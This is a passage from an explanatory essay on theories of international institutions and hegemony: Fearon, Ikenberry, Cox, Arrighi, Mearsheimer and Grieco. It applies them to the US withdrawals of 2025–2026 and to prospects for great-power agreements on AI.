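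He models the bargaining as a war of attrition, in which two states prefer different deals and each holds out until one gives in. Suppose that each state loses 5 a year without an agreement, and gains 1 a year from the deal it prefers and nothing from the other. If both discount the future by 10 per cent a year, the model's least efficient outcome has an average delay of one year and a 63 per cent chance of agreement within that time. If they discount it by only 2 per cent, the average delay rises to five years and the chance of agreement in the first year falls to 18 per cent. Patient governments hold out longer because they put more value on the future years of a better deal and mind the wait less.

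Fearon finds this pattern in actual negotiations, which often stall over who will give way. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, governments made the key concessions just before the American negotiators' authority expired in 1967. He interprets the early nuclear arms race similarly. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles was willing to pay for an arms race because he expected the Soviet bloc to give way first. In 1955 he wrote that the bloc could not "indefinitely sustain the effort to match our military output", and he did not want to give up this bargaining power for little in return.

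Fearon recognises a bias in this evidence. States seldom negotiate seriously over rules they could not enforce, so the fear of cheating will look unimportant in the negotiations that do take place. His result also depends on states having only two deals to choose from. If they can propose any compromise, they agree immediately in some models and only after a long delay in others.

Even with these limits, the objection weakens Keohane's claim about new rules more than his claim about old ones. States with an existing agreement have already settled its terms, at least until one of them demands a change, while states without one will fight hardest over the terms they expect to last longest. When neither side knows how much the other would suffer without a deal, the one that would suffer less holds out longer and tends to get its way. Hegemons may therefore have been useful in founding institutions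 partly because other states could not hope to outlast them.

Fearon also distinguishes hard bargaining from concern about relative gains. A state that fears its partner's future strength may refuse even better terms, because the partner cannot credibly promise to show restraint once it is stronger. The more the state cares about the future, the more reason it has to refuse.

### Ikenberry's bargain

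It is hard to see why weaker states would join an order led by a strong state if that state cannot promise restraint. Ikenberry tried to answer this in *After Victory* (2001), a study of the settlements that follow major wars. The winner of such a war can dominate the other states, leave them to themselves, or use its temporary advantage to build institutions that will still favour it when it is weaker. Weaker states fear both domination and abandonment, so they accept the winner's leadership in return for its offer to act through common rules, give them a say and stay involved. The winner gives up some freedom of action but needs less coercion, and the rules preserve part of what it won.

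In *Liberal Leviathan* (2011), Ikenberry applies the idea to the US-led order after 1945, a hierarchy in which allies could still influence decisions in Washington. He argues that democracies are better at this kind of bargain because outsiders can follow their debates and lobby their officials.

The bargain works only if others believe the leader will restrain itself. Suppose an ally gains 4 by joining an order whose leader keeps to the limits, loses 6 if it comes to depend on the leader and is then exploited, and gets 0 by staying out. It should join only if it thinks the chance of restraint is at least 60 per cent. Elections make restraint harder to believe in, because a democracy can show its partners what its current government intends but not what the next one will want. If each of the next two elections has a 70 per cent chance of producing a restrained government, the chance that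 both will is only 49 per cent, which is below the ally's threshold.

### The American withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration has tested Ikenberry's bargain. According to Kahler's *Global Governance in the Twenty-First Century* (2026), the United States has withdrawn from the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's cultural agency UNESCO, the Paris Agreement on climate change, the UN Human Rights Council and 66 other international agencies and groups. It has also imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court. It has criticised the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank but has not threatened to leave them, and its central bank still works with other central banks through the Bank for International Settlements. Kahler explains that these institutions are exceptions because nationalist governments and the elites who support them still need international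 finance.

The withdrawals count heavily against the claim that institutions can restrain the state that leads them. The administration left deliberately, not because it misjudged the consequences. In a February interview with Maben (2026), *John Ikenberry on whether the Liberal International Order can Survive Trump 2.0*, Ikenberry recalled Marco Rubio's confirmation hearings as secretary of state in January 2025. Rubio told senators that the old order no longer served the United States and that others were using it against the country. A government with that view has little reason to worry about getting a reputation for leaving institutions.

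Other states have behaved more as Ikenberry's theory predicts. It implies that partners will look for alternatives once the leader drops its restraint, and Kahler reports that Canada has agreed reciprocal tariff cuts with China and sped up trade talks with South American countries. But he also finds that allies who depend on American protection have struggled to depart from Washington's line on China. The administration has implicitly threatened to withdraw that protection when bargaining over tariffs. Allies who stay under such pressure are probably not doing so because they think the bargain is fair. Their position looks more like the one Gilpin described, in which the hegemon exploits the system it governs.

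American law still places some limits on the president. Ikenberry told Maben that leaving NATO would take an act of Congress, although a president can badly weaken the alliance without one. He wants Congress to recover its role in decisions on tariffs and security so that a single president can do less damage. Even then, he expects other governments to remain mistrustful, because Trump's return to office showed them that a change of president may not be permanent. Kahler, who is more pessimistic, argues that a hierarchy is stable only if the stronger side can credibly promise to respect the bargain, and that none of today's major powers can do so.

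Keohane's claim about existing rules has held up better. In the 1930s, other countries followed the United States into protectionism. According to Kahler, other countries have responded to recent US tariffs by speeding up trade agreements with one another, and the WTO's membership is still growing. This is better evidence than Keohane had in 1984, because the strongest state is now working against some of the rules and other states are still following them. But the evidence covers only a short period, and in trade, states can benefit from a rule even if the largest economy ignores it.

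### Which order might survive?

Ikenberry distinguishes two orders that people often treat as one: the Western liberal order centred on the United States, and a wider, rules-based order that he ties as much to the United Nations as to American power. He told Maben that one could imagine a liberal order without an American hegemon, led by a group of countries or by another great power. He said institutions are "very hard to kill". Some will have less money or fewer members and others will come under more Chinese influence, but middle powers such as Canada, Japan and South Korea have their own reasons to keep them going until the United States wants to return.

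In the same interview, Ikenberry also conceded that he thought a collapse of the order had become more likely, and that a powerful state committed to the system remains "the ideal situation". Gilpin required nearly the same of a hegemon. Ikenberry differs from him mainly in thinking that the institutions can survive until such a state reappears.

A sceptic can reply that the surviving order may not be the liberal one. The UN-centred order rests on state sovereignty. If it outlasts the American-centred order, much of international law will survive, but the belief that membership should move states towards democracy may not.

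An organisation's survival is also a low standard for judging whether its rules survive. The WTO still exists, but the United States disabled its Appellate Body, which heard final appeals in trade disputes. Some members then set up their own appeals arrangement. This is evidence of resilience among states that want binding rulings, but the arrangement does not bind states that stay out of it. Realists such as Mearsheimer go further and argue that institutions reflect the interests of the great powers to begin with.

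Kahler considers who else could sustain or rebuild global governance. He doesn't expect China to replace the United States, partly because other states would resist and partly because no country is likely to regain the lead the United States had in 1945. He is equally doubtful about a concert of great powers, in which those powers jointly manage world affairs. The most famous concert, in nineteenth-century Europe, consisted of conservative governments that wanted to preserve the existing order, whereas China, Russia and the United States all want to change it. He also thinks dividing the world into spheres of influence would fail, because many of the countries inside the spheres are now strong enough to refuse.

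He puts more hope in middle powers, regional organisations, and networks of officials, companies and campaign groups. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has called for middle powers to build coalitions "issue by issue", and such coalitions have precedents. When the United States abandoned a Pacific trade agreement, the remaining countries completed it without the US or China, the two largest economies, and China has since applied to join. At a WTO meeting in March 2026 that most observers considered a failure, some members still produced a legally binding agreement on electronic commerce that others can sign.

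Kahler admits that each of these candidates has serious limits. The middle powers allied with the United States need its protection. The large emerging economies in the BRICS group disagree with one another on major issues and have been reluctant to take on the burdens of leadership. The European Union is the strongest of the regional bodies, but its members disagree over how to respond to China. Companies avoid offending the governments of large markets, and many campaign groups lost their funding when Washington dismantled its foreign aid agency. Kahler quotes critics of Carney's plan who complain that "the sentiment was fine, but the practice is missing". They argue that many regional and bilateral deals do not amount to effective global governance.

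A coalition of the willing also leaves out the states whose conduct it most needs to change. At the 2025 UN climate conference, Saudi Arabia, Russia and others blocked a plan for moving away from fossil fuels. The plan's supporters later met separately in Santa Marta, Colombia, but China, India and the United States, the three largest emitters of greenhouse gases, did not attend. A middle-power agreement on AI would have the same problem if neither the United States nor China joined it, although the members could still regulate what companies sell in their own markets.

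Kahler accepts that some problems, such as nuclear arms control, require the major powers. He counts AI among the dangers they all want to avoid, and thinks they can manage such dangers with simpler institutions than trade or climate change would need. For nuclear risks, he considers military consultation and rules for managing crises more realistic than new treaties. He notes that the Trump administration appears to have rejected multilateral agreements on AI, but he thinks less formal arrangements remain possible. The Shenzhen understanding, reached five months after he wrote, is one such arrangement. In repeated-game terms, it could still hold if each side valued the relationship enough and could detect the other's breaches. Kahler warns that erratic leaders weaken even modest cooperation between major powers, and monitoring cannot predict what those leaders will do.

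## What does the theory of world hegemony say about international institutions?

Keohane and Ikenberry explain institutions by what member states get out of them. Robert Cox, a Canadian scholar who had worked at the International Labour Organization (ILO), asked instead how a leading state gets others to treat its rules as their own. He answered in a 1983 essay, "Gramsci, Hegemony and International Relations", which a Spanish journal published in translation as *Gramsci, hegemonía y relaciones internacionales* (Cox, 2016).

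Cox took the idea of hegemony from Antonio Gramsci, a founder of the Italian Communist Party, who wrote about it in a fascist prison between 1929 and 1935. Gramsci wanted to know what revolutionaries in Western Europe could learn from the Russian revolution. The Russian state had been formidable but had little support from the rest of society. In the West, churches, schools and newspapers taught people habits that fitted the existing order, and the propertied classes had made concessions to workers in return for their acceptance. A party that seized the government there would still have faced a society that supported the old order. Gramsci compared power to Machiavelli's centaur, half man and half beast, because it combines consent with force. Under hegemony, rulers rely mainly on consent and keep force for exceptional cases.

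Cox sets a higher bar for world hegemony than Kindleberger or Gilpin did. He calls the mere control of some countries by others "domination". A state becomes hegemonic, in his sense, when it founds an order whose rules are universal in form and which most states within its reach find compatible with their interests. The order also has to join social classes across borders. People in many countries come to depend on the same international system of production, and they defend its rules at home. Poorer countries copy parts of the leader's model while the same groups stay in power, which Gramsci called a "passive revolution".

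By this standard, Cox counts two hegemonic periods, the British one from 1845 to 1875 and the American one from 1945 to 1965. The interwar years are hard for Krasner to explain but not for Cox, who holds that a very large economy doesn't amount to hegemony. Cox describes 1875–1945 as a time when protection replaced free trade, which conflicts with Krasner's finding that trade opened between 1900 and 1913, though Cox calls his dates provisional. Writing in 1983, he thought the American order might be rebuilt with more political management, break up into economic blocs around the great powers, or face a joint challenge from the Third World.

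### How international organisations carry hegemony

According to Cox, a hegemonic order produces international organisations, which also help to extend it. The dominant state usually starts them, or at least supports them, and consults a few second-rank states before the rest. The voting rules at the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank favour the dominant powers. Most other large organisations give each state one vote, but Cox thinks states with more real economic and political power still have more informal influence.

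International institutions spread rules that help the leading economic interests expand, with enough exceptions to make the rules bearable for everyone else. The Bretton Woods institutions, for example, gave governments more room to protect jobs than the gold standard had, as long as national policy stayed consistent with a liberal world economy.

International institutions also legitimate some policies over others. When the OECD recommended monetarism, which fights inflation by restricting the supply of money, it strengthened those in each government who worried more about inflation than unemployment. "Tripartism", in which governments, employers and unions negotiate together, developed in the rich countries, and the ILO recommends it to all the others. Anderson writes in *Force and Consent* that the United States secured the full cover of the United Nations for the 1991 Gulf War and, with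 the Soviet Union no longer in the way, could use the Security Council as a "portable ideological screen".

Cox is especially pessimistic about what individuals can do from inside international institutions. If an economist from a poor country joined the World Bank to change its lending, Cox would expect her to end up transferring to her country only the bits of "modernisation" that suit the people already in charge of it. He compares hegemony to a pillow, which absorbs the blows until the attacker finds it comfortable.

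International institutions also absorb opposing ideas and turn them into support for the existing order. "Self-reliance" began as a demand that poor countries develop on their own terms, outside the control of the world economy. Cox says that development agencies took over the word and applied it to do-it-yourself welfare programmes, which kept rural people self-sufficient and out of the cities.

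Ikenberry could accept most of these facts. He also thinks the postwar leader gave weaker states a say and made concessions to them. He treats their say as a real limit on the leader, while Cox treats it as part of how the leader keeps control. Deciding between them would require cases in which weaker states used their say to oppose something the leader badly wanted. Cox doubted they could win much this way. He argued that even if Third World radicals controlled the international organisations, they would achieve nothing, because the organisations have no roots in popular politics. He thought change had to start with new political coalitions inside countries. If he is right, a UN majority for strict AI rules would matter little unless a strong movement within the United States or China also wanted them, though this is an inference from an essay that predates the issue.

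### Arrighi's sequence of hegemonies

Giovanni Arrighi, an Italian sociologist, applied the theory to a much longer period in *The Long Twentieth Century* (1994). He counts three world hegemonies, the Dutch, the British and the American. Each belongs to a "systemic cycle of accumulation", in which one complex of governments and businesses leads the growth of world capitalism. A Genoese cycle preceded these three. The dates below come from *Hegemony Unravelling—2* (Arrighi, 2005).

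| Cycle | Period | Leading organisations | Turn to finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genoese–Iberian | 15th to early 17th century | A city-state and its merchants abroad | Around 1560 |
| Dutch | Late 16th to late 18th century | The United Provinces and their chartered companies | Around 1740 |
| British | Mid-18th to early 20th century | The United Kingdom and its worldwide empire | During and after the depression of 1873–96 |
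| American | Late 19th century onwards | A continent-sized state with multinational companies, military bases and institutions of world governance | Since the 1970s |

Each cycle begins with a material expansion. Businesses invest in trade and production, earn good returns and reinvest them, and the main centres help one another grow. Eventually profits exceed what anyone can reinvest without driving margins down. Competition becomes fierce, and owners hold more of their capital in liquid form and lend it out. Arrighi describes the whole cycle with Marx's formula M–C–M′, in which money (M) turns into commodities (C) and then into a larger sum of money (M′).

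The old leader is best placed to profit from lending, so it recovers wealth and power for some years, as the United States did under Reagan and Clinton. Arrighi thinks such recoveries cannot last, and he quotes the historian Fernand Braudel, who called financial expansion "a sign of autumn". Lending to governments and households in difficulty shifts income from people who would spend it to people who would pile up more money. That worsens the original glut and turns the losers against the order.

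Before a change of leader, the old centre lends to the new one and collects interest, which makes the old centre look stronger than it is. Wars then complete the change, and the debts reverse. Britain used the plunder of India during and after the Seven Years' War to buy back its national debt from the Dutch. In the next transition, Britain bought far more American arms, machinery and food during wartime than it could pay for out of current income.

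This changes how to read Cohen's claim that American power never declined as much as people thought, because a financial boom in New York would be a symptom of decline rather than evidence against it. Gowan, in *Contemporary Intra-Core Relations and World-Systems Theory*, identifies the underlying disagreement, which is that Gilpin puts military and political capacity first, while Arrighi treats it as a support for dominance in production.

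The theory's weak point is timing. In *Chaos and Governance in the Modern World System* (1999), Arrighi and Silver compare present instability with the passage from Dutch to British and from British to American hegemony. Gowan recounts in *After America* that they diagnosed a long American decline when American supremacy seemed to be at its height. By 2005 Arrighi was writing of the "terminal crisis" of US hegemony. More than twenty years later no successor has taken over, and two completed transitions are too few to tell how long a terminal crisis should last.

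Michael Hardt and Antonio Negri complained that nothing new can ever happen in Arrighi's scheme. In *Rough Road to Empire*, Arrighi denies having claimed this or having named Japan as the next hegemon. He replies that each leader reorganised the system on a larger scale than the last, so a later cycle never simply repeats an earlier one. That is fair, but it also means we can infer less about the next cycle from the earlier ones.

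Like Cox, Arrighi separates hegemony from domination. A leading state has hegemony when others believe its leadership serves their interests as well as its own. This belief adds to the power the state gets from its money and weapons. If the belief fades, the state has to use threats or payments to get what others used to do willingly, even if it is as well armed as before. Arrighi thought the occupation of Iraq had this effect, and that it damaged the credibility of American military power, weakened the dollar's central position and made China more attractive as a leader in East Asia. Kahler describes threats, made during tariff talks, to withdraw military protection from allies. These would count as domination under the same definition.

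### How much of hegemony is force?

Neo-Gramscians, who apply Gramsci's ideas to world politics, have described the years since the 2008 financial crash as a "global organic crisis", in which an old order is dying and nothing has replaced it. In *(Re)introducing world hegemony into the 'global organic crisis'*, Pass (2024) accuses them of "ontological shallowness", meaning that they reduce the world to shared ideas and the conscious actions of classes. As a result, he argues, they say too little about coercion, militarism and geopolitical rivalry and cannot explain why structures change. He also disagrees with liberals such as Ikenberry, who blame the turmoil on the collapse of the liberal order. Drawing on Arrighi, he attributes it to a deeper crisis of American hegemony and of the global free-market system it supports.

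Pass's charge is only partly fair to Cox. The 1983 essay keeps Gramsci's image of power as a centaur, which combines consent and coercion, and it mentions that British sea power made weaker countries obey the rules of the market. But Cox's account of the period after 1945 covers institutions and doctrines and leaves out American bases and alliances, and most of the ways he thinks organisations support hegemony rely on consent. Webb and Krasner's evidence supports Pass here, since the countries that kept trading freely were largely those that American forces protected.

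Pass doubts that the United States can keep using political and military means, including against its Western European allies, to make up for what he calls "incurable structural conditions". He sees no ready successor to the present economic system. He thinks its only serious challenger is the right-wing populism of politicians such as Trump, Viktor Orbán and Javier Milei, which does not yet have a coherent alternative.

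### Could the theory be wrong, and who is the ruling class?

Neo-Gramscian theory is hard to test because it can easily explain different outcomes. A neo-Gramscian can call it consent when poor states accept a rule and absorption when they resist and win a concession.

Cox replies that he never meant to produce laws of behaviour. He says Gramsci's concepts are loose until they are applied to a particular situation, and he wrote elsewhere that "theory is always for someone and for some purpose". *Gramsci meets emergentist materialism* (Pass, 2018) offers a philosophical defence. A chemist can shut out outside influences and test one mechanism, but nobody can do that with the world economy, so we should expect rough tendencies rather than exact regularities. This excuses a failure to give dates, but some possible event must still be able to count against the theory.

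Cox's essay does, however, make the testable claim that hegemonic institutions give subordinate groups some satisfaction without damaging the vital interests of the leading class. An institution that regularly imposed heavy losses on the richest states' most powerful firms, against their opposition, would be evidence against this claim. But "vital" has to be defined in advance, because otherwise any loss the firms survive can be said not to have damaged a vital interest.

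The other common complaint concerns the ruling class itself. According to *Transnational Elite Theory* (2020), the French political scientist Bertrand Badie agrees that the elites who benefit from the present order are alike and stick together, but objects that the theory sounds like a conspiracy theory. It is also hard to tell from the theorists' work who belongs to this class. In *Beyond Empire and Terror*, a later work, Cox describes American power working through "compliant elites in both public and private spheres", and his account includes multinational companies, allied armed forces, intelligence services and the media. Elsewhere he called the network that steers the world economy a *nébuleuse*, French for a nebula, and defined it as "governance without government".

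One can reply that class rule doesn't require anyone to be in charge. Gramsci noted that landed aristocrats governed England while industrialists grew rich, because the aristocrats knew what society would not let them interfere with. This answers the charge that the theory depends on a conspiracy, but it makes the theory even vaguer. If those who govern need not belong to the ruling class, listing who holds office or sits on a committee proves very little. The researcher has to show which policies were ruled out and why.

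### Companies, technical standards and AI

Neither Cox nor Arrighi wrote about AI. The nearest Gramscian work on technical rules concerns "multistakeholder" bodies, in which companies and campaign groups sit beside governments. One example is ICANN, which manages the internet's names and addresses. A post on the academic blog Progress in Political Economy traces the idea to American business management in the 1960s. In the 1970s and 1980s, Klaus Schwab and his World Economic Forum used it to argue that companies should help solve global problems, and it spread through the United Nations after the 1992 Rio conference on sustainable development. The post argues that the idea gave corporations legitimacy as rule-makers and drew critics into partnerships where they posed less of a threat.

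The idea has caught on in internet, environmental and development policy but hardly at all in finance or security. The paper argues that powerful interests use it where they meet organised resistance, and that in finance they already have the self-regulation they want. Influential states of the global South oppose it and prefer rules made between governments. The paper also predicts that a world without a hegemon would have fewer global norms and more disputes over them. If AI followed the same pattern, companies would probably help write technical standards for commercial systems, while governments alone would set the rules on military uses.

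*Socialized Systems of Generative Artificial Intelligence and the Roles of Technological Organic Intellectuals* (2025) applies Gramsci to AI. It describes a dominant bloc of large technology companies, venture capitalists, friendly policymakers and major institutional customers. Founders such as Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg serve the bloc as "organic intellectuals", Gramsci's term for people who work out and spread the outlook of a class. They use their platforms to make company-led development look like common sense, while the companies lobby for favourable regulation. The founders exert this influence through persuasion, which is separate from their companies' control of compute.

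The article also divides the world into an American and a Chinese system of AI. It says the Chinese system, which relies on heavy state investment and cheap, openly released models, is fracturing the dominant bloc without offering a more democratic alternative. This complicates any claim of world hegemony in AI, because a country that dislikes American terms can turn to the Chinese system.

This argument is conceptual and includes no case study of how a particular AI rule came about. The article calls the neo-Gramscian literature on digital technology "now emerging" and names three works, but it describes only one, by a scholar named Shad, as a study of global AI governance. Shad writes about the neglect in AI ethics of "subaltern voices", meaning those of people with little power. A proper test of Cox's account would trace a technical standard for AI from the firms that drafted it to the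 states that adopted it, and would also search for cases in which the firms lost.

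## Why does Mearsheimer hold that the liberal order had to fail?

John Mearsheimer sees great powers behind international institutions, where Cox saw a ruling class. "Bound to Fail" (2019) describes institutions as rules that great powers write for their own benefit, obey while it suits them, and ignore or rewrite once a vital interest is at stake. He still thinks an interdependent world needs institutions, and that great powers find them useful for managing weaker states.

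Mearsheimer argues that the liberal order was fundamentally flawed from the start. In 2019, when many people blamed Donald Trump for the order's troubles, Mearsheimer thought those troubles had helped bring Trump to power. Trump had won an election while attacking the order, so many voters must already have turned against it. Events since then fit this reading fairly well. Joe Biden took the United States back into the Paris Agreement in 2021, and Trump withdrew it again after returning to office.

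### The number of great powers decides what an order can be for

Mearsheimer classifies orders by membership (international or bounded), strength (thick or thin) and purpose. The great powers use an international order mainly to cooperate with one another, while the members of a bounded order use it mainly to compete with outsiders.

An order's purpose can be realist, agnostic or ideological. In a realist order the great powers put the balance of power ahead of everything else. In an ideological order one dominant state tries to spread its own political system. The dominant state in an agnostic order still runs the institutions and punishes defiance, but it doesn't mind how other countries govern themselves. Mearsheimer counts a liberal order as ideological, as a communist order under a dominant Soviet Union would have been.

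The distribution of power then determines which kind of international order is possible:

| Great powers | Aims of the sole great power | International order |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more | – | Realist |
| One | To spread a universal ideology | Ideological (liberal, if the ideology is liberalism) |
| One | No universal ideology to spread | Agnostic |

When there are two or more great powers, each has to worry about the others and put security before ideology. Mearsheimer thinks this would be true even if all of them were liberal democracies. A sole great power has no equal to fear, so it can pursue its ideology. A liberal international order is therefore possible only when there is a single great power and it is liberal. If today's China or Russia were the only great power, Mearsheimer would expect an agnostic order, because neither government has a universal ideology to spread. He thinks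 the Chinese government's legitimacy rests more on nationalism than on communism.

Mearsheimer dates the liberal order from about 1990. By his account, the Cold War had a thin international order, which dealt largely with arms control, and two thick bounded orders, one Western and one communist. He classifies the Western order as realist because, despite its liberal features, its main purpose was to contain the Soviet Union.

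The rule does not allow for a state that is far ahead of all others but still faces one serious rival, which is how some scholars describe the United States today.

### Four causes of failure

After the Cold War, the United States and its allies set out to extend Western institutions to the rest of the world, open the world economy and spread democracy. Mearsheimer thinks this went well until about 2004. NATO and the European Union took in new members, governments founded the WTO in 1995, and China joined it in 2001. The setbacks that followed were failure in Iraq and Afghanistan, the 2008 financial crisis, the conflict over Ukraine from 2014, and the 2016 votes for Brexit and Trump. He attributes the decline to four causes.

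The first is nationalism, which works against the spread of democracy. Mearsheimer (2019), in *Realism and Restraint*, explains that liberal states try to spread democracy anyway because they believe that everyone has the same rights, that only a liberal state can protect those rights, and that democracies do not fight one another. Liberalism also has a tolerant side, which should discourage interference, but he thinks powerful liberal states ignore it because they are sure they know what a good society looks like.

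People in countries targeted for regime change usually want to run their own affairs. Mearsheimer adds that most countries lack deep support for individual rights. Much of his evidence comes from the Cold War. The 1953 coup in Iran gave the United States an ally for about 25 years, but Iran then became an enemy, and Iranians still remember the coup. He cites research by Lindsey O'Rourke, who found that most American coup attempts did not achieve even their short-term goals. Sharing an ideology doesn't help much either, since communist governments in Eastern Europe resented taking orders from Moscow. Some states also resist for security reasons, as Russia did from the mid-1990s when it opposed NATO's enlargement.

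Nationalism would have undermined the liberal order even if unipolarity had lasted. On Mearsheimer's theory, only a state without a rival would attempt social engineering on such a scale. But nationalism doesn't always work against a liberal order. In Poland and the Baltic states it was a reason to join Western institutions, which offered protection from Moscow. Nationalism seems to defeat democracy much more reliably when outsiders impose it than when a country's own people want it.

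The second cause is the conflict between national sovereignty and institutions that make decisions for their members. The European Union goes furthest, with common laws, a common currency for most members and largely open internal borders. Voters dislike decisions by officials they cannot remove, and many see large-scale immigration as a threat to national identity. Failed attempts at regime change made the conflict worse by producing refugees. None of this depends on China, so it too would have caused trouble in a unipolar world, though how much is less clear. Britain left the EU, but no other member has followed, and most members still share a currency. This suggests that states will delegate only so much, but it does not prove that heavy delegation must fail.

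The third cause is the harm that open markets did within the liberal democracies. Mearsheimer borrows the term "hyperglobalization" from the economist Dani Rodrik for a world economy with very few barriers to trade and capital movements. It moved jobs abroad, held down some workers' wages, widened inequality and made financial crises more likely to spread. Those who were harmed then voted against the order. This would also have happened without a rival great power, but it is the weakest support for the claim that the order was bound to fail, because governments after 1990 could have kept more of the Bretton Woods system's controls on capital and protections for jobs, or done more for the people who lost out.

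The fourth cause is China's rise, which on Mearsheimer's account ended unipolarity. American leaders helped China into the world economy partly because they expected it to become a liberal democracy as it grew richer. It did grow richer, but it stayed a one-party state. If his typology is right, this cause would be enough without the other three, because an international order cannot be liberal once there is a second great power. The order also helped bring about its own end, since an open world economy sped up China's growth. But that growth had already started with China's market reforms, which began in 1978, more than a decade before the liberal order by Mearsheimer's dating.

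### What if the United States became the only great power again?

The first three causes make a dominant state less willing to maintain a liberal order, and the fourth removes its freedom to do so. Without China's rise, the United States might still have grown tired of exporting democracy, but there would have been no rival great power to make the order realist. In a footnote to "Bound to Fail", Mearsheimer suggests that if China stumbled and unipolarity returned, the result would probably be an agnostic order.

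Mearsheimer is less confident in *Realism and Restraint*, adapted from his book *The Great Delusion* (2018). He says that liberal democracies, and especially their elites, have a "crusader impulse", and that if China's growth collapsed, the United States would find it hard to abandon "liberal hegemony", his name for the policy of remaking the world in America's image. He hopes that American leaders would eventually learn restraint from repeated failure. The two predictions are compatible if they have already learned it. The second Trump administration shows little interest in making other countries democratic, which is some evidence that they have, at least for now.

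Hendrickson, in *John Mearsheimer and the Future of the Damaged Liberal Dream*, finds it peculiar that Mearsheimer gives the liberal creed such "supreme power" over American policy. The objection is awkward for Mearsheimer because realists normally explain what states do by their security, not their beliefs. He answers that beliefs matter more when a state has no rival to punish its mistakes. This answer is consistent, but it makes American conduct after 1990 depend heavily on what Americans happened to believe. People can change their beliefs, so the timing and manner of the failure were probably less fixed than the word "bound" suggests.

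### One thin order and two thick ones

Mearsheimer predicts that three realist orders will replace the liberal one. The United States and China will each lead a thick bounded order, mainly to compete with the other. A thin international order spanning both will mostly oversee arms control and keep the world economy working. He also expects it to give climate change more attention than before.

This resembles the Cold War, except that the American and Soviet orders traded very little with each other, while the American and Chinese economies are closely connected. The thin order therefore has to manage far more economic activity than its predecessor did, and economic competition between the two sides will be much more intense. Mearsheimer considered Russia the weakest of the three great powers. He thought it likely to move away from China and towards the United States over time, because a strong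 neighbour is more dangerous than a strong country across an ocean.

The American retreat from universal institutions and the talks between Washington and Beijing on a few shared dangers both fit Mearsheimer's forecast. Climate policy contradicts it, at least in the United States, and so does Russia's continued closeness to China. The worst mismatch is in the American-led order. If the United States needs a thick order to compete with China, it should be strengthening its ties with allies, but it has imposed tariffs on them and threatened to stop protecting them. Mearsheimer could reply that states do not always act in their strategic interest, and he has often criticised American policy on those grounds. But in that case we can infer from the distribution of power only what a sensible government would do, which may not be what a given president does.

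### "No great power will weaken itself"

Mearsheimer holds that no great power will sign an agreement that diminishes its power. This leaves a good deal of room for serious limits on a technology that matters for war, though at first it seems to rule them out.

Two great powers can accept equal limits that leave the balance between them unchanged. They can agree to keep a weapon away from third countries, which protects the lead of both and was part of the appeal of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They can also set up ways to prevent accidents and misunderstandings without either side losing power. The claim rules out only an agreement that one side expects will make it weaker.

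Whether an agreement makes a country weaker depends on the comparison. Its government can compare the agreement with its present position or with the position it expects to be in without one. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, Japan accepted a limit on its battleships at three-fifths of the tonnage allowed to the United States and to Britain. That was a loss measured against Japanese ambitions. But the United States could have built far more ships than Japan in an open race, so the treaty may have left Japan closer to its rivals than it would otherwise have been. Japanese naval officers disagreed about this at the time, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

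If we allow the second comparison, Mearsheimer's claim becomes more plausible but harder to test, because we can explain almost any agreement a great power signs by saying that its leaders expected something worse without it. The claim is more informative if we apply it before the signing, by asking what each government expects to happen without a deal.

Applying this argument to AI goes beyond what Mearsheimer wrote in 2019, but the United States and China may have incompatible expectations that make a limit hard to agree on. If China's leaders expected to catch up, they would dislike a limit on training compute that froze an American lead, while the United States would dislike one that let China draw level. Both governments could accept a limit only if each feared the race more than it valued its chance of winning.

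### Relative gains

The claim about power draws on an older argument about relative gains. The realist Kenneth Waltz, quoted in an Open University course on international relations, wrote that even large gains for both sides will not bring two states to cooperate "so long as each fears how the other will use its increased capabilities". Joseph Grieco's *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) used this argument directly against Keohane and other liberal institutionalists. Grieco argued that they misunderstood how anarchy, the absence of any government above states, affects a state's willingness to cooperate. In his view, they worried about cheating but overlooked that a state may reject an agreement even if everyone would keep it.

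Grieco expressed the idea in a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

Here V is what a state gains from an agreement, W is what its partner gains, and k is how much the state minds the gap between them. U is what the agreement is worth to the state after accounting for that gap. Suppose A gains 4 and B gains 6. For A, the agreement is worth 4 − 2k. If k is 1, that is 2, and A signs. If k is 2, the agreement is worth zero, and if k is any higher, A refuses, even though signing would have left it 4 better off.

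Grieco thought k was above zero even between allies. It should be higher between rivals, because a rival is more likely to use its gains against you.

Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, accepts the basic assumptions of realism but finds two problems with how Grieco applied them. One is that Grieco wrote that a state will refuse, leave or sharply limit its part in an arrangement if its partners gain more, but his own formula lets a state cooperate in some of these cases. The formula takes the state's own gain and subtracts the gap between the two states' gains, weighted by a factor k. In Lieshout's example, one state gains 25 and the other 60. If k is 0.7, the agreement is worth 25 − 0.7 × 35, or 0.5, to the first state, so it signs even though its partner gains more than twice as much.

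The other problem is that Grieco left out what happens if there is no agreement. In Lieshout's example, a state facing certain destruction by an enemy will join an alliance that can save it, however much more its ally gains. The same reasoning applies to a race that harms both sides. Suppose that without a deal A would lose 10 and B would lose 8. For A, no deal is worth −10 − 2k, while the deal in which A gains 4 and B gains 6 is worth 4 − 2k. The deal is better by 14 whatever k is, because B ends up 2 ahead in both cases.

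Compensation can also help. If k is 3, A refuses the split of 4 and 6. But if B hands over 0.3, A has 4.3 and B has 5.7, and the deal is worth 4.3 − 3 × 1.4, or 0.1, to A. This works for money or trade concessions, but badly for military capabilities, which a state can hardly hand over in small portions.

The outcome therefore depends on k, but nothing in the formula determines whether k is high or low. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, addressed this with a different model, in which states care only about how well they do themselves. They worry about a rival's larger gain when the rival could later use it to attack them profitably. If an attacker would lose little enough by fighting, cooperation breaks down. If it would lose a great deal, a gap in gains does little harm and the states can cooperate. Concern about relative gains therefore comes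 from the dangers states face and is not a fixed part of their character.

S. V. Miller (2024), in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, agrees with Powell and, following the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner, also argues that when states bargain over how to divide something, all gains are relative, because more for one is less for the other. In 1993 China and India agreed to respect the existing line on their disputed border, a line China had largely imposed in 1962. India signed even though it got less than it wanted. Miller also points out that the repeated prisoner's dilemma, on which Keohane relied, assumes that both players survive to the next round, so it doesn't apply when one side can eliminate the other.

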